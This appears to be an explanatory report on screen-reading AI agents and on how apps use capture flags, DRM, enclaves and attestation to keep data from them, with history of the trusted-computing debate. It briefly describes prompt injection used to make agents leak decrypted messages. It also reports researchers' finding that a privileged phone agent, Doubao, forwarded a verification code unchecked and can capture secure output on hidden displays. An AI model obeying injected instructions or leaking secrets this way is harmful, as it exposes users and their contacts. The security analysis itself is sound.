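# Using copy protection, secure enclaves and device attestation to keep data from AI agents that read the screen

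## How an agent reads a screen, and four ways to hide from it

A screen-reading agent is an AI system that reads a display, as images or as text from the interface, and may then click and type. People use such agents to order food, fill in forms and test software, often in apps that weren't designed for them. In March 2026, Google's Gemini assistant began operating six Android apps made by other companies. By 12 November, the list of permitted apps that Google sends to phones included 114, with 20 more in testing (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*).

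Some developers who do not want an agent to read all or part of their app use tools made for other purposes: the setting that blanks a window in a screenshot, the copy protection on streamed films, sealed areas of a processor, and signed reports that prove to a remote server what software a device runs. Whether these tools reliably keep data from an agent, and what drawbacks they have for the device's owner, depends largely on how the agent gets the screen's contents.

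### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, describes the short cycle an agent repeats. A program sends the model a task in ordinary words, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model replies with an action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point or typing a string. The program performs the action on the machine and returns the result, which for a screenshot is an image. The model examines the image and picks its next action. The cycle ends when the model answers in plain text or the program reaches its limit on turns.

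Claude has 17 such actions. One of them, zoom, captures a small region at full resolution, so the model can read text that is illegible in a shrunken picture of the whole screen. The model can also send several actions at once, usually ending with a new screenshot to check what happened. OpenAI recommends a variant for its GPT-6 Astra model that follows the same cycle, except that the model writes a script to click and take screenshots, and the program runs it.

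The model has no direct access to the machine. A separate program captures the screen, and the model receives only what that program captures. Any protection therefore has to act before or during the capture. Afterwards the screenshot is an ordinary image file, and it usually leaves the device. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, sends screenshots and page text to the company's servers, and OpenAI cautions that turning off its storage setting does not rule out every kind of retention.

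### Four routes to the content

Most agents read the screen with the operating system's ordinary screenshot function. *Tactile*, a 2026 paper on desktop agents, describes control by screenshot as the dominant approach, and *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on desktop, mobile and web tasks, captures the entire screen at every step. Operating systems usually require permission to use this function. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the company's Codex agent on a Mac needs the Screen Recording permission to see an app and the Accessibility permission to click and type in it.

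A screenshot captures everything on the screen, whether or not the agent needs it. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of phone agents, argues that an agent sent to book a ticket needs to see the whole screen, and so also receives incoming message notifications and any banking app visible behind the task.

An agent can read a screen without screenshots by using the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the interface that the system gives to screen readers and similar aids. Each entry describes one element, such as a button and its label, so the agent gets the words directly. Agents in *OS-Omni* can use screenshots, the tree or both, but the benchmark's main results rely on screenshots because not every app exposes clean data about its interface. *Tactile* (2026) tries to make more use of the tree, but reports that real apps often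 expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. Blanking the screenshot does not in itself remove whatever text the tree contains.

A phone's maker can sign its own software with privileges that the operating system grants to nobody else, including screen-capture rights that no downloadable app can get. Zou and colleagues examined one agent with such privileges, the Doubao Mobile Assistant, and found that its components may read the frame buffer (the memory that holds the finished picture before it is displayed), capture output that apps have marked as secure, inject taps and keystrokes, and run other apps on a virtual display that the user does not see. The researchers call this set of permissions "God Mode".

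Finally, an agent can run with its own virtual display. Anthropic's reference set-up runs a small Linux desktop inside a container, an isolated software environment, and draws it on a virtual display with no monitor attached. Several companies rent out similar browsers and desktops by the session. In these set-ups, whoever runs the agent also controls the operating system the app runs on, so any request from the app to hide a window from the agent goes to software that the operator controls.

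### A passcode and five observers

One example is enough to compare the protections. A customer opens a banking app, which shows a six-digit one-time passcode that expires within a few minutes. The customer has to enter the code somewhere else to prove that they are present.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes large US banks detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks still accept, or are moving towards accepting, agents that can view an account but not act in it. These banks have reason to worry about passcodes on screen, because an agent that is only allowed to look could read one and use it to act.

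An agent can easily read such a code. A sample task in OpenAI's developer guide has the model open the details of a parcel delivery and report the locker's four-digit pickup code from a screenshot. Zou and colleagues told Doubao to forward a recently received message to another contact. The message contained a verification code, and the agent copied and forwarded it without checking the contents. Their test also shows a limit of the example, which assumes that the bank's own app displays the code. If the code arrives by text message, the messaging app displays it, and nothing the bank does to its own window will hide it.

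Five observers might see the passcode.

- The snapshot feature is part of the operating system and saves pictures of the screen at intervals, for the owner to search later. Recall, on some Windows PCs, is the best-known case: once the owner opts in, it saves the active screen every few seconds, according to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*. It does not click or type. The passcode will have expired long before anyone finds it in the archive, though the account number next to it will not have.
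- The installed agent is a program that the owner downloaded and gave permission to look. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's desktop app, describes one. Claude asks before it uses each application, but there is no sandbox between it and those applications, and it can see anything visible on the screen or in the apps the owner has allowed. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default and advises users not to grant access to banking apps at all.
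- The built-in agent came with the device and holds privileges that the maker reserved for it. Doubao is one; so is Gemini when it operates other apps, through a framework that Google's *Android Computer Control* restricts to assistants preloaded by the phone's maker.
- The remote agent runs on a machine somewhere else, in a container or a rented virtual desktop. It signs in with the customer's credentials and opens the bank's app or website there, so the passcode appears on a display that the customer may never see.
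- The camera points at the display from outside.

No software setting can stop a camera from recording what a person can see on a display. People who work on copy protection call this the analog hole. How much it matters depends on the secret. A film recorded off a television is a poor copy, but a photograph of a six-digit code is as good as the original. An agent can also use a camera without a person's help. In the research system *See-Control* (2025), an agent operates a smartphone with a robotic arm. It works from vision alone and sends no commands to the phone's software, so all it needs from the phone is a visible screen. The setup is clumsy, and the researchers present it as the simplest baseline for the task. The arm has one contact point, so it can make only single-finger gestures, and the agent has to work out how to do things like going back, which takes one command through the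 phone's debugging interface.

### Four protections

A capture-exclusion flag is a setting an app puts on its window to ask the operating system to leave that window out of screenshots and recordings. A window with the flag set is called a protected window. Windows has had the feature since Windows 7. Microsoft's reference page, *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, describes two versions, one in which the window appears in the capture with no content and one in which it doesn't appear at all. Microsoft suggests, for example, using the second to keep a screen recorder's own buttons out of the recording. Android's flag also keeps the window off displays that Android does not treat as secure, such as a television the phone is casting to. Google's guide for app developers, *Secure sensitive activities*, recommends the flag for banking apps and password managers, to protect against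 malicious apps that collect screenshots in the background and scammers who use legitimate screen-sharing software to watch a victim's phone.

Neither company guarantees that its flag will prevent capture. Microsoft says its flag covers only a specific set of public operating system features and, unlike a security feature or copy protection, offers no guarantee against, for example, someone photographing the screen. A 2013 post on Microsoft's developer blog called the flag "just an obstacle, not a security measure". Google says its version handles most cases of screen recording but not all, and tells developers not to rely on it against hostile apps that draw over the window.

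Hardware DRM (digital rights management) is copy protection that keeps decrypted video inside protected hardware, where ordinary software can't read it. Film studios and streaming services wanted it because they distrust the viewer, who owns the computer and can run any software on it. The film arrives encrypted, and a protected part of the chip decrypts it and passes the frames towards the display. The operating system knows where the video sits on the screen but not what is in it, so a screenshot shows a blank rectangle there. This protection is stronger than the flag, which relies on the operating system to withhold a picture it already has. It is also narrower, because it covers only video that a service encrypted in advance. It normally doesn't cover a passcode that an app draws on the screen as text.

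A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor or of memory that the rest of the system is meant to be unable to read, even if malicious software fully controls the operating system. Security papers often call much the same thing a trusted execution environment. Phone makers use enclaves to hold encryption keys and fingerprint data, and cloud companies offer them to customers who want to process data on a rented server without letting its operator see the data. Zou and colleagues show how a device might set up an enclave in Aura, their design for a safer phone operating system. When the phone powers on, code fixed in the chip checks the program that starts next, and that program checks the operating system and the component that will run in the enclave. The component gets its protected memory only if its hash, a short number computed from its code, matches the expected one. An enclave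 protects only what is in its memory. A bank could use one to store the key from which its app computes passcodes, but the passcodes have to leave the enclave for the customer to read them.

Remote attestation lets a distant server check what hardware and software a device runs, using a statement signed by the device's hardware. It comes out of trusted computing, an effort begun around 2000 to build chips into computers that measure their software and report on it. The chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts. To check a device, the server sends it a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old statement. The server then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it accepts. Aura includes such a step so that an app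 or a distant service can confirm that the system is unaltered before releasing sensitive data.

Attestation helps the bank decide whether to send the passcode to a device at all, but it doesn't hide anything on the screen. It is meant to give the server an accurate report of the device's software, even if the owner would rather send a false one.

### What would count as reliable

Whether a protection is reliable depends on whom it has to stop. A flag that blocks the snapshot feature may not stop the remote agent, and nothing that happens inside a computer stops the camera. So each later section that tests a protection will check it against the same five observers.

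Protections also differ in how much access an observer needs to get past them. Some require only a permission that any user can grant with a click. Others require administrator control of the machine, software signed by the device's maker, or physical access to the chip in a laboratory. An installed agent acting alone usually has little of this access. OpenAI's Codex, for example, cannot log in as an administrator or approve a privacy prompt on its own behalf, but its owner can do both. A protection that only an administrator can remove will therefore stop an agent from prying against its owner's wishes, but it won't stop an owner who is willing to help the agent see the screen.

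A protection fails open when it stops working and lets the data through without warning. The Windows flag works only while the Desktop Window Manager, the component that assembles the picture of the desktop, is running. If it is not, an app that does not check for this will go on showing a passcode that its developer believes is hidden. But on versions of Windows that lack the option to remove a window from captures, the same request blanks the window instead, so the content still stays out of the capture. Aura is stricter still. If any check fails at start-up, the protected component does not load and no agent can run on the phone. This is safer for the passcode, but it can also stop the owner from using an agent, because a phone can fail a check for reasons unrelated to theft.

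## The case for apps shutting agents out

In May 2025 Signal, a messaging app owned by a nonprofit foundation, began using the capture-exclusion flag to hide its Windows chats from an AI feature. Journalists, politicians and human rights workers rely on Signal's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants' devices decrypt messages. Those devices decrypt each message before displaying it, so software that reads the screen doesn't have to break the encryption.

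### Signal and Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows archive of screenshots, on 20 May 2024 and withdrew it after a public outcry. The original version was on by default and stored the text it extracted without encryption. A year later Microsoft brought Recall back with changes. *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, a post by the ad-blocker maker AdGuard, describes them. Owners now had to opt in, Windows encrypted the archive, and a filter tried to leave out card numbers and identity documents. Owners could also exclude specific apps.

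A computer's owner could exclude Signal from Recall, but Signal's developers had no equivalent setting. Microsoft kept private browsing windows out of Recall automatically and offered nothing similar to developers of other kinds of app. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, argues that private messages deserve at least as much caution as private browsing. Signal could use only the flag, which hides a window from Recall and also from every other screenshot program. Its desktop app now sets the flag by default on Windows 11, under the name Screen security.

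With the setting on, Signal's window looks the same as before on the monitor but comes out blank in screenshots. Users can turn the setting off in the privacy menu, where Signal warns them that Windows may then capture their chats for features that may not be private, and asks them to confirm. According to jlund, the setting was meant to be easy to disable but hard to disable by accident.

Signal acknowledged the drawbacks. The flag blocks all screenshots of a chat, though people often have good reasons to take them. It may also interfere with accessibility software, such as magnifiers for people with poor sight. Signal set the flag by default on every Windows 11 machine, but Recall ran only on Copilot+ PCs, a newer class of computer, and only if the owner had opted in. As a result, many people who didn't have Recall could no longer take screenshots of their chats.

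jlund describes the result as copy protection that works for the user instead of against them. (The term "DRM" in Signal's post refers to the capture-exclusion flag, not to hardware DRM.) The usual complaint about copy protection is that it makes a computer obey a film company against the wishes of the person who bought the computer. Signal's users get the same blank rectangle, but they chose the app for its privacy and can switch the protection off, which a film service does not let its viewers do. The inversion depends on that switch. Without it, the flag would again impose a developer's decision on the owner, however good the developer's intentions.

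### Brave and AdGuard

The Brave browser followed Signal and blocked Recall in version 1.81. In *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, Sahib says Signal partly inspired the block. His main worry is that Recall could save a person's whole browsing history in a lasting database, which would be especially dangerous for someone with an abusive partner.

Brave had a better tool than Signal for blocking Recall. Recall skips private browsing windows, so Brave tells Windows that every tab is private. Ordinary screenshots still work, and users can allow Recall again in Brave's settings. This supports Signal's complaint, because Microsoft had already built a control that blocks Recall without blocking anything else, but only browsers could use it. Sahib asks Microsoft to offer it to all privacy-minded developers.

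AdGuard added a setting to its Windows program that disables Recall. According to AdGuard, the setting comes on automatically when a user enables the program's Tracking Protection. The company objects that a PIN is enough to open Recall's archive after the initial setup, and that researchers have found card details that Microsoft's filter missed. AdGuard's block raises fewer questions about who is in charge than Signal's, which hides Signal's own window, because the computer's owner installs AdGuard to change how Windows behaves.

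### From snapshots to agents

Signal warned in a 2025 post that agents with broad permissions would be a greater threat than Recall, which only takes pictures of the screen, because they could break down the barrier between apps and the operating system. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has since developed this argument. An agent that runs errands for someone needs access to many apps at once. In an interview for Nolan's *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker said that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and that such access "really nullifies our reason for being". At Davos in January 2026, according to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she added that an attacker could hijack a system that has root access, meaning full control of the device.

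In prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. An attacker who can't break Signal's encryption might instead get an agent to hand over messages that the phone has already decrypted.

In November 2026 Signal extended its block to the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that a captured chat goes to whatever local database or remote server the assistant uses, outside Signal's control. On iOS 27, Signal now blocks all screenshots of its app by default. On Android, it turns screenshots off only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, and it shows a prompt that lets the user turn them back on.

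*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, explains why Signal's screenshot blocking differs between platforms. On many Android phones other than Google's Pixel, Signal can't reliably tell when a user tries to take a screenshot, so a permanent block would make screenshots fail with no explanation. On the Mac, Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots, and advises users to exclude Signal in Siri's settings.

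In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change as a useful new barrier. Whittaker herself calls it incomplete because an agent might also read messages from files stored on the device.

Signal rejects two answers that assistant makers can give, that a chat need not leave the device and that they can process it on servers where even their own staff can't see it. As jlund points out, a model running on the owner's computer could still scan files to build a profile for advertisers. Whittaker objects to confidential computing, the use of secure enclaves on a company's servers, because the company still decides how much privacy to provide. Fight for the Future's campaign page, *AI SNITCHES*, proposes continuing audits of agents by independent researchers, which would let outsiders check a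 company's promises but still leave the company to choose what to promise.

### The person at the other end

In June 2026 Whittaker responded to a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports her saying that, in Signal's case, such access would amount to "a kind of a backdoor". The word seems wrong for the person who knowingly switched Copilot on, but it fits better for the rest of the family, who may not know it is there.

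Chat apps, unlike banks, can argue that blocking agents protects people other than the user. A bank customer who lets an agent read a passcode mostly puts their own account at risk. A conversation contains other people's words, and the phone's owner can't consent on their behalf. Those people may not know there is anything to consent to. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that people can't always tell whether a contact has let a company's chatbot into the conversation.

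An agent can also override a sender's limit on how long a message lasts. Several chat apps offer disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a chosen time. According to AdGuard, Recall saved these by default, so a message could remain in its archive after the chat app had deleted it. Companies that run assistants may keep copies too. EFF has reported that Google stored people's exchanges with Gemini for 72 hours even if they had turned off their activity history.

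The argument from consent is strong against automatic capture, because a friend whose computer saves the screen every few seconds decides nothing about any particular message and may have forgotten that the feature is on. It is much weaker against an agent that the friend asks to summarise one chat, because the friend is then choosing to share it. Friends could already betray a confidence by taking a screenshot of a chat and uploading it, and Freedom of the Press Foundation concludes that the problem is more about trusting people than about technology. But a friend who takes a screenshot has chosen to keep a particular message.

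*I TRUST YOU BUT YOUR AI AGENT IS A SNITCH*, a post addressed to developers, suggests they pledge that their agents will declare themselves in a chat and send nothing to a company's servers unless everyone agrees. This would protect people even when a friend uses an agent on purpose, but only if developers keep the pledge.

### Protection at only one end

Signal's block works only on the device where it is switched on. Signal's help page, *Screen Security*, says the setting doesn't stop anyone else from taking a screenshot on their own device. anoni.net's article notes that a single unprotected device may be enough to let an assistant read a whole group's messages. That device could be a Mac, an Android phone on which Signal can't detect the assistant, or any phone whose owner has switched the block off.

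The problem grows with the size of the group. Suppose that nine in ten devices have working protection, and that one person's protection doesn't depend on another's. The chance that every device in a conversation is protected is then 81 per cent for two people and about 35 per cent for ten.

Signal's defenders can turn this weakness into an argument for blocking by default, because nobody can change the settings on a friend's phone. Apple now lets owners bar Siri from chosen apps, through a list that arrived on phones with iOS 27.2, according to anoni.net's article. Unlike Signal's block, the list leaves ordinary screenshots alone, but it protects a friend's messages only if the owner knows about it and adds Signal. Gemini's automatic screen reading has no such list, so an Android owner has to turn it off for every app or none. A default that Signal sets for everyone protects both people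 in a conversation unless one of them turns it off, so a control for owners can't replace a control for developers if the aim is to protect the other person.

A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) suggests that Signal should also tell users when someone else in a chat has Recall on, so that they could choose what to write. But each person's device would then have to report its owner's settings to everyone else in the chat, which would itself reduce privacy.

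Signal's off switch is hard to reconcile with this argument. Whittaker says that turning the protection off may expose a user's contacts as well as the user, yet Signal lets any user do it without asking them, and the 2025 Windows warning did not mention contacts. If Signal treated the contacts' consent as decisive, it would not offer the switch. Instead, it leaves the final decision about each device to the person using it.

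### The opt-out Signal wants

Signal treats screenshot blocking as a stopgap. In 2025 jlund asked operating system makers to let developers refuse built-in AI access to sensitive information in their apps, and said that Signal would drop any platform that stopped being suitable for private messaging. In 2026 Whittaker asked more specifically for a simple, documented way for developers to opt their apps out of AI access through the screen, files, notifications and other channels, without impairing the apps' intended functions. She also asked for better documentation of how the AI assistants work. Signal's developers had spent months forensically investigating Android and iOS to find out how the assistants get data from apps.

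Microsoft and Google declined to comment on Signal's November announcement, and Apple did not immediately respond, according to *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026). But Whittaker writes that Google and Apple are discussing the matter with Signal, and that she is cautiously optimistic.

An opt-out from built-in assistants would not stop agents that people install themselves. Whittaker gives the example of Meta's Muse, which can read apps through the accessibility permissions that users are encouraged to grant during setup. She wants tools to block these agents too. Such a tool would have to distinguish an agent from a screen reader that uses the same permissions, or it would also block the people the permissions are meant to help.

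### What has to be true

This position depends on the flag working against the software it is supposed to stop. That is easier to ensure with Recall, because Microsoft makes both the feature and the flag, and tells developers in its documentation that Recall respects the flag. It is much harder with an assistant that has privileged capture rights, such as the one on the Doubao phone, which some Chinese apps have blocked.

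The position also depends on the claim that the app, not the owner's agent, should decide what the agent may read. Signal is about the best candidate for that power, because people choose it for its privacy, its block also protects their contacts, and they can undo the block. But Whittaker's proposed opt-out is open to any developer, including a shop that wants to stop agents from comparing its prices, and she does not say whether owners could reverse it. If they could, their contacts would be exposed whenever they did so, as they are now. If they could not, every developer would have a veto over what the owner's own software may read on the owner's screen.

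## The case for leaving the last word with the owner

More than twenty years ago, computer companies proposed a similar veto to shut out unapproved film players and web browsers. Critics replied that nobody should be able to make a computer work against its owner. This dispute, known as the trusted computing controversy, produced most of the objections that people now raise when a service shuts out an AI agent, along with two technical proposals for meeting them.

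### Four changes to the PC

In 2000, an industry alliance that came to include Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD published its first specification for a security chip, now called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). IBM was selling laptops with such a chip by May 2002, and the alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. Microsoft had a larger plan to combine this kind of chip with changes to the processor and to Windows. It introduced the plan in June 2002 under the code name Palladium and later renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (Microsoft, 2003).

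Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a paper he wrote as EFF's staff technologist, describes the four changes that Microsoft had in mind.

- Memory curtaining stops programs from reading one another's memory. Even the operating system cannot look inside.
- Secure input and output carries keystrokes to an app, and the app's picture back to the screen, by a route that no other software can read.
- Sealed storage encrypts a file so that only the program that saved it can open it, and only on the same computer.
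- Remote attestation proves to an outsider what software the computer is running.

Secure output would have given any app the protection that a bank now wants for its passcode. Microsoft (2003) listed frame grabbers, programs that copy the picture on the display, among the threats it meant to stop in a technical FAQ. Schoen thought this protection was a real benefit. He objected to the form of remote attestation that the companies proposed, but thought one change to it would make the rest of the plan acceptable. Other critics rejected the whole plan.

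### Whose rules the computer enforces

In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, asks, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" He was criticizing a plan called "trusted computing", which he renamed "treacherous computing". A chip in the computer would hold keys that the owner could never see, and programs could use them to decide which documents the owner could open. In one of his examples, a boss sends an email describing an illegal policy. If the email opens only on the company's computers, an employee can forward it to a reporter, but the reporter can't read it.

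Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, made a similar charge in economic terms. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that the new PCs would be more trustworthy for software vendors and film studios but less trustworthy for the PCs' owners, because ultimate control would pass to whoever wrote the software.

Schoen makes a narrower argument. Suppose a film service uses a player that doesn't make copies. If the service can't tell which program is asking for the film, a customer can substitute a player that does. With remote attestation, the service sends the film only to a computer that proves it is running the approved player, and the other three features then keep other programs from reading the film. The service can't tell from a changed fingerprint whether a virus or the owner changed the software, so the system keeps the owner out as it would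 any other attacker.

The most detailed reply came from Safford (2002), an IBM researcher speaking for himself. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, he answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ after trying the chip under both Windows and Linux. He wrote that the chip executes nothing and only answers requests, so it cannot stop a program from running. He also said that the lists of approved hardware and banned serial numbers Anderson had described did not exist. According to Safford, the chip's designers wanted to protect the owner's keys and files from outside attack, and had not hardened it against an owner with laboratory tools, as serious copy protection would require. He called copy protection "stupid", but thought condemning the chip for supporting it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

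Microsoft replied that users would decide whether to turn the new features on, and that anyone could write programs for them without asking Microsoft. Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003), a trade magazine article, reported that the features would be off when a computer was sold. Microsoft also denied that the system was itself copy protection, though it agreed that other companies could build copy protection on it.

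Safford won the argument about the chip. Anderson's revised FAQ describes it as a passive component, though he presents this as a change in the design. Schoen also told readers that a trusted computing PC would run whatever software they liked.

But the replies did not settle who controls the computer. According to Microsoft's FAQ, copy protection enforces the rules a user has accepted even if the machine's owner later tries to get round them. An owner can therefore accept or refuse the rules, but cannot accept them and then change their mind. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles*, called this a very narrow sense of control, in which people control a computer if they can switch it on and off.

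### Services that refuse disapproved software

In 2003 some online banks said that they required Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Customers got in with other browsers by setting those browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Microsoft's MSN site briefly refused rival browsers, and users got round that block in the same way. Schoen argued that remote attestation would end this workaround, because customers could send only an accurate report of their software or none. A site might block other browsers for reasons unrelated to security, such as making sure that visitors see its advertisements.

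Developers of the technology answered that nobody has to provide an attestation report. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned blog post, gives the best version of this argument. It says that Schoen compares a world with attestation to an imaginary one in which the same services exist without it. According to the post, some companies will offer a service only if they can protect their data, so attestation would create services as well as restrict them. If customers hated the terms, a competitor could make a fortune by offering better ones.

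This is plausible for a film rental that a studio would not otherwise allow, but less so for services that already exist. According to Schoen, the Trusted Computing Group's draft principles suggested that a bank that did not insist on attestation "might not stay solvent for long", though he pointed out that no bank insisted on it at the time. The draft also condemned coercion but allowed it where an industry thought it necessary to stay in business. Schoen noted that most firms describe their controversial decisions this way. Competition helps little when only one company sells what a customer wants. For example, someone who wants to read the *New York Times* but dislikes its privacy practices cannot solve the problem by reading a different newspaper.

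Anderson predicted that by 2008 the cost of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable". This did not happen on PCs. Stallman wrote in a 2015 postscript that the chips had failed as a way to verify copy protection and were "not dangerous". He reversed that judgement in 2022, partly because the new version of the chip supported remote attestation properly. By then Google was also checking whether Android phones ran an official version of the system, and some banking apps would not work on GrapheneOS, a modified Android that people choose for its privacy. The critics were wrong about the date and the device, but Schoen had given the example of a bank refusing a customer because of the customer's software.

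### Rivals locked out

Samba is free software that lets other kinds of computer share files with Windows machines. Its developers worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol by studying it, without needing Microsoft's help or agreement. Schoen argued that if Windows computers had demanded attestation, Microsoft could have shut Samba out permanently.

In his 2004 comments, Schoen argued that attestation can shut out less common systems even if no company intends it. A service that relies on attestation has to decide which reports to accept. Establishing that each new system is safe might cost millions of dollars, so the service will start with the systems that most of its customers use. People with other systems then find that fewer things work, and some of them switch, which gives the service even less reason to vet those systems. Before attestation, Samba's developers could do all the compatibility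 work themselves. With it, the larger company has to spend money to let a small rival in, and has little incentive to do so.

Schoen's example of a well-meant check is Netrek, an online game with public source code. To prevent cheating, its servers accepted only official copies of the game program. The developers wanted outsiders to be able to write their own versions, but a new version could not join a game until someone had examined and approved it.

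Anderson was more worried about files. A law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients might need permission from every one of them before it could switch word processors. The blogger rightly replied that sealed storage, which Schoen had praised, causes this kind of lock-in, because it ties a file to one program even if the computer never reports to anyone. Schoen acknowledged that sealed storage could make lock-in worse, but his proposed remedy dealt only with attestation.

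Schoen illustrates sealed storage with a private diary that a virus can copy but not read. An AI agent could not read the diary from the disk either, even if the diary's owner wanted it to, unless the diary program allowed it.

### Identifying the user

Each chip contains a unique permanent key, and signing every report with it would reveal which computer had sent the report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, obtained government documents about Palladium under freedom of information law. EPIC reported that, according to the documents, the technology embeds "unique machine identifiers", a problem similar to the serial number Intel had put in its Pentium processors.

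Microsoft replied that any program could read a processor's serial number, whereas the chip's permanent key would stay hidden unless the user agreed to its use. For ordinary transactions, the computer would create new random keys. An outside company would check that each one came from a genuine machine and issue a certificate that didn't identify the machine. But that company can match each new key to the permanent one, so it could identify users if it worked with the websites or if someone obtained its records.

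Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need to trust that company. In outline, their scheme works like this:

1. The chip chooses a secret number, which it never reveals.
2. An issuer, such as the chip's manufacturer, checks once that the chip is genuine and then signs the secret without seeing it. The signature serves as a kind of membership card.
3. When a server asks what software the computer is running, the chip signs the report and adds a mathematical proof that it holds a valid card. The proof reveals neither the card nor the secret.
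4. The server checks the proof using the issuer's public key. It learns that a genuine chip signed the report, but not which chip.

Each proof looks different, so a server can't link two visits, and even the issuer can't trace a proof to a particular chip. If the user and the server prefer, the chip can use a pseudonym, which lets the server recognise a returning visitor. If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, servers can recognise and reject proofs made with it.

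The Trusted Computing Group adopted the anonymous attestation scheme, but implementing it in chips proved harder than designing it. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues later found severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 standard's interfaces for it, and set out to fix them in *One TPM to Bind Them All*. Schoen considered anonymous attestation a clear improvement but only a "second-best solution". It hides which computer is making the request, but the server can still see what software that computer runs and refuse the request.

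### Owner override

To remedy refusal, Schoen proposed letting owners decide what their computers report. He had the idea by October 2002, after people working on trusted computing asked their critics how to redesign the technology so that it mainly helped users. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) already called it Owner Override.

Normally the chip signs the fingerprints it recorded as the computer's software started. With owner override, the owner could tell the chip to sign a different set. Schoen's magazine article *Give TCPA an Owner Override* (December 2003) specifies that the owner would have to be physically present at the machine, so a virus could not give the instruction remotely. The server could not tell the difference, because the chip would sign the owner's chosen fingerprints just as it signs real ones. In 2004 Schoen suggested giving owners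 a copy of the signing key, a simpler way to get the same result.

An attestation would then prove only that either the computer was running the reported software or its owner had chosen to report something else. For example, suppose a bank sends a passcode only to phones with approved software, and any change to a phone's software alters its fingerprints.

| What happened to the phone | No attestation | Ordinary attestation | Attestation with owner override |
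|---|---|---|---|
| Malware changed the system without the customer's knowledge | The bank can't tell | The bank can tell | The bank can tell |
| The customer changed the system on purpose | The bank can't tell | The bank can tell | The bank can tell only if the customer allows it |
| A scammer talked the customer into changing the system and hiding it | The bank can't tell | The bank can tell | The bank can't tell |

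A bank that worries only about malware loses almost nothing if the owner has the last word. Princeton CITP's blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* argued that override would keep most of the security benefits and largely remove the loss of control. Schoen himself listed several things override would rule out. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheats, and researchers who borrow volunteers' computers for large calculations could not be sure the results were genuine. It would also be hard to protect people from their own mistakes, which is the gap the scammer in the table exploits.

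### Why the industry declined

Schoen wrote that by December 2003 the companies had "resisted the Owner Override idea". His 2004 comments give the fullest account of their reasons, though he opposed their position. Members of the Trusted Computing Group told him that owners should sometimes be subject to rules they can't change. Their example was two companies that share trade secrets under a contract. If the company receiving the documents could falsify its computers' reports, its promise to protect them would be worth less.

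The unsigned blog post was blunter, comparing override to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. It argued that attestation would become so useless that EFF might as well ask the industry to drop it. The comparison goes too far, since override would let owners falsify reports only about their own computers, and only in person. An employer could still check the machines it owns, and a bank could still detect malware. But the reports would be useless to a server that needs protection from the computer's owner, and the services the industry hoped to sell to film studios needed that protection.

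Schoen offered compromises. In one, organisations could check each other's computers only if they had registered with each other in advance. In another, checking a signature would take a server so much computing that a company could verify a few business partners but not millions of customers. He reported that some people in the industry found such ideas absurd because they made trust in a device harder to establish. He intended this, because he considered such trust harmful in some cases and useful in others.

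The Trusted Computing Group still lists owner control among its goals. Its chips let owners withhold a report, and anonymous attestation lets them hide which computer sent it, but owners cannot change what the report contains.

### From Web Environment Integrity to reCAPTCHA

In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have brought remote attestation to the web by letting a site ask a visitor's device for a signed description of its software before serving a page. According to EFF, WEI's creators said they only wanted to give websites the information that apps already get. EFF objected that sites could refuse visitors who block ads or tracking, or people with poor sight or photosensitive epilepsy who use add-ons to change how pages look. Google dropped the proposal that year, which EFF credits to public outrage.

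In May 2026 Google announced a new version of reCAPTCHA, its widely used test for telling people from bots. EFF calls the new check reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification and describes it as experimental. A website displays a QR code, the visitor scans it with a phone, and the phone proves to Google that it is an acceptable device. Google then tells the site that the visitor has passed.

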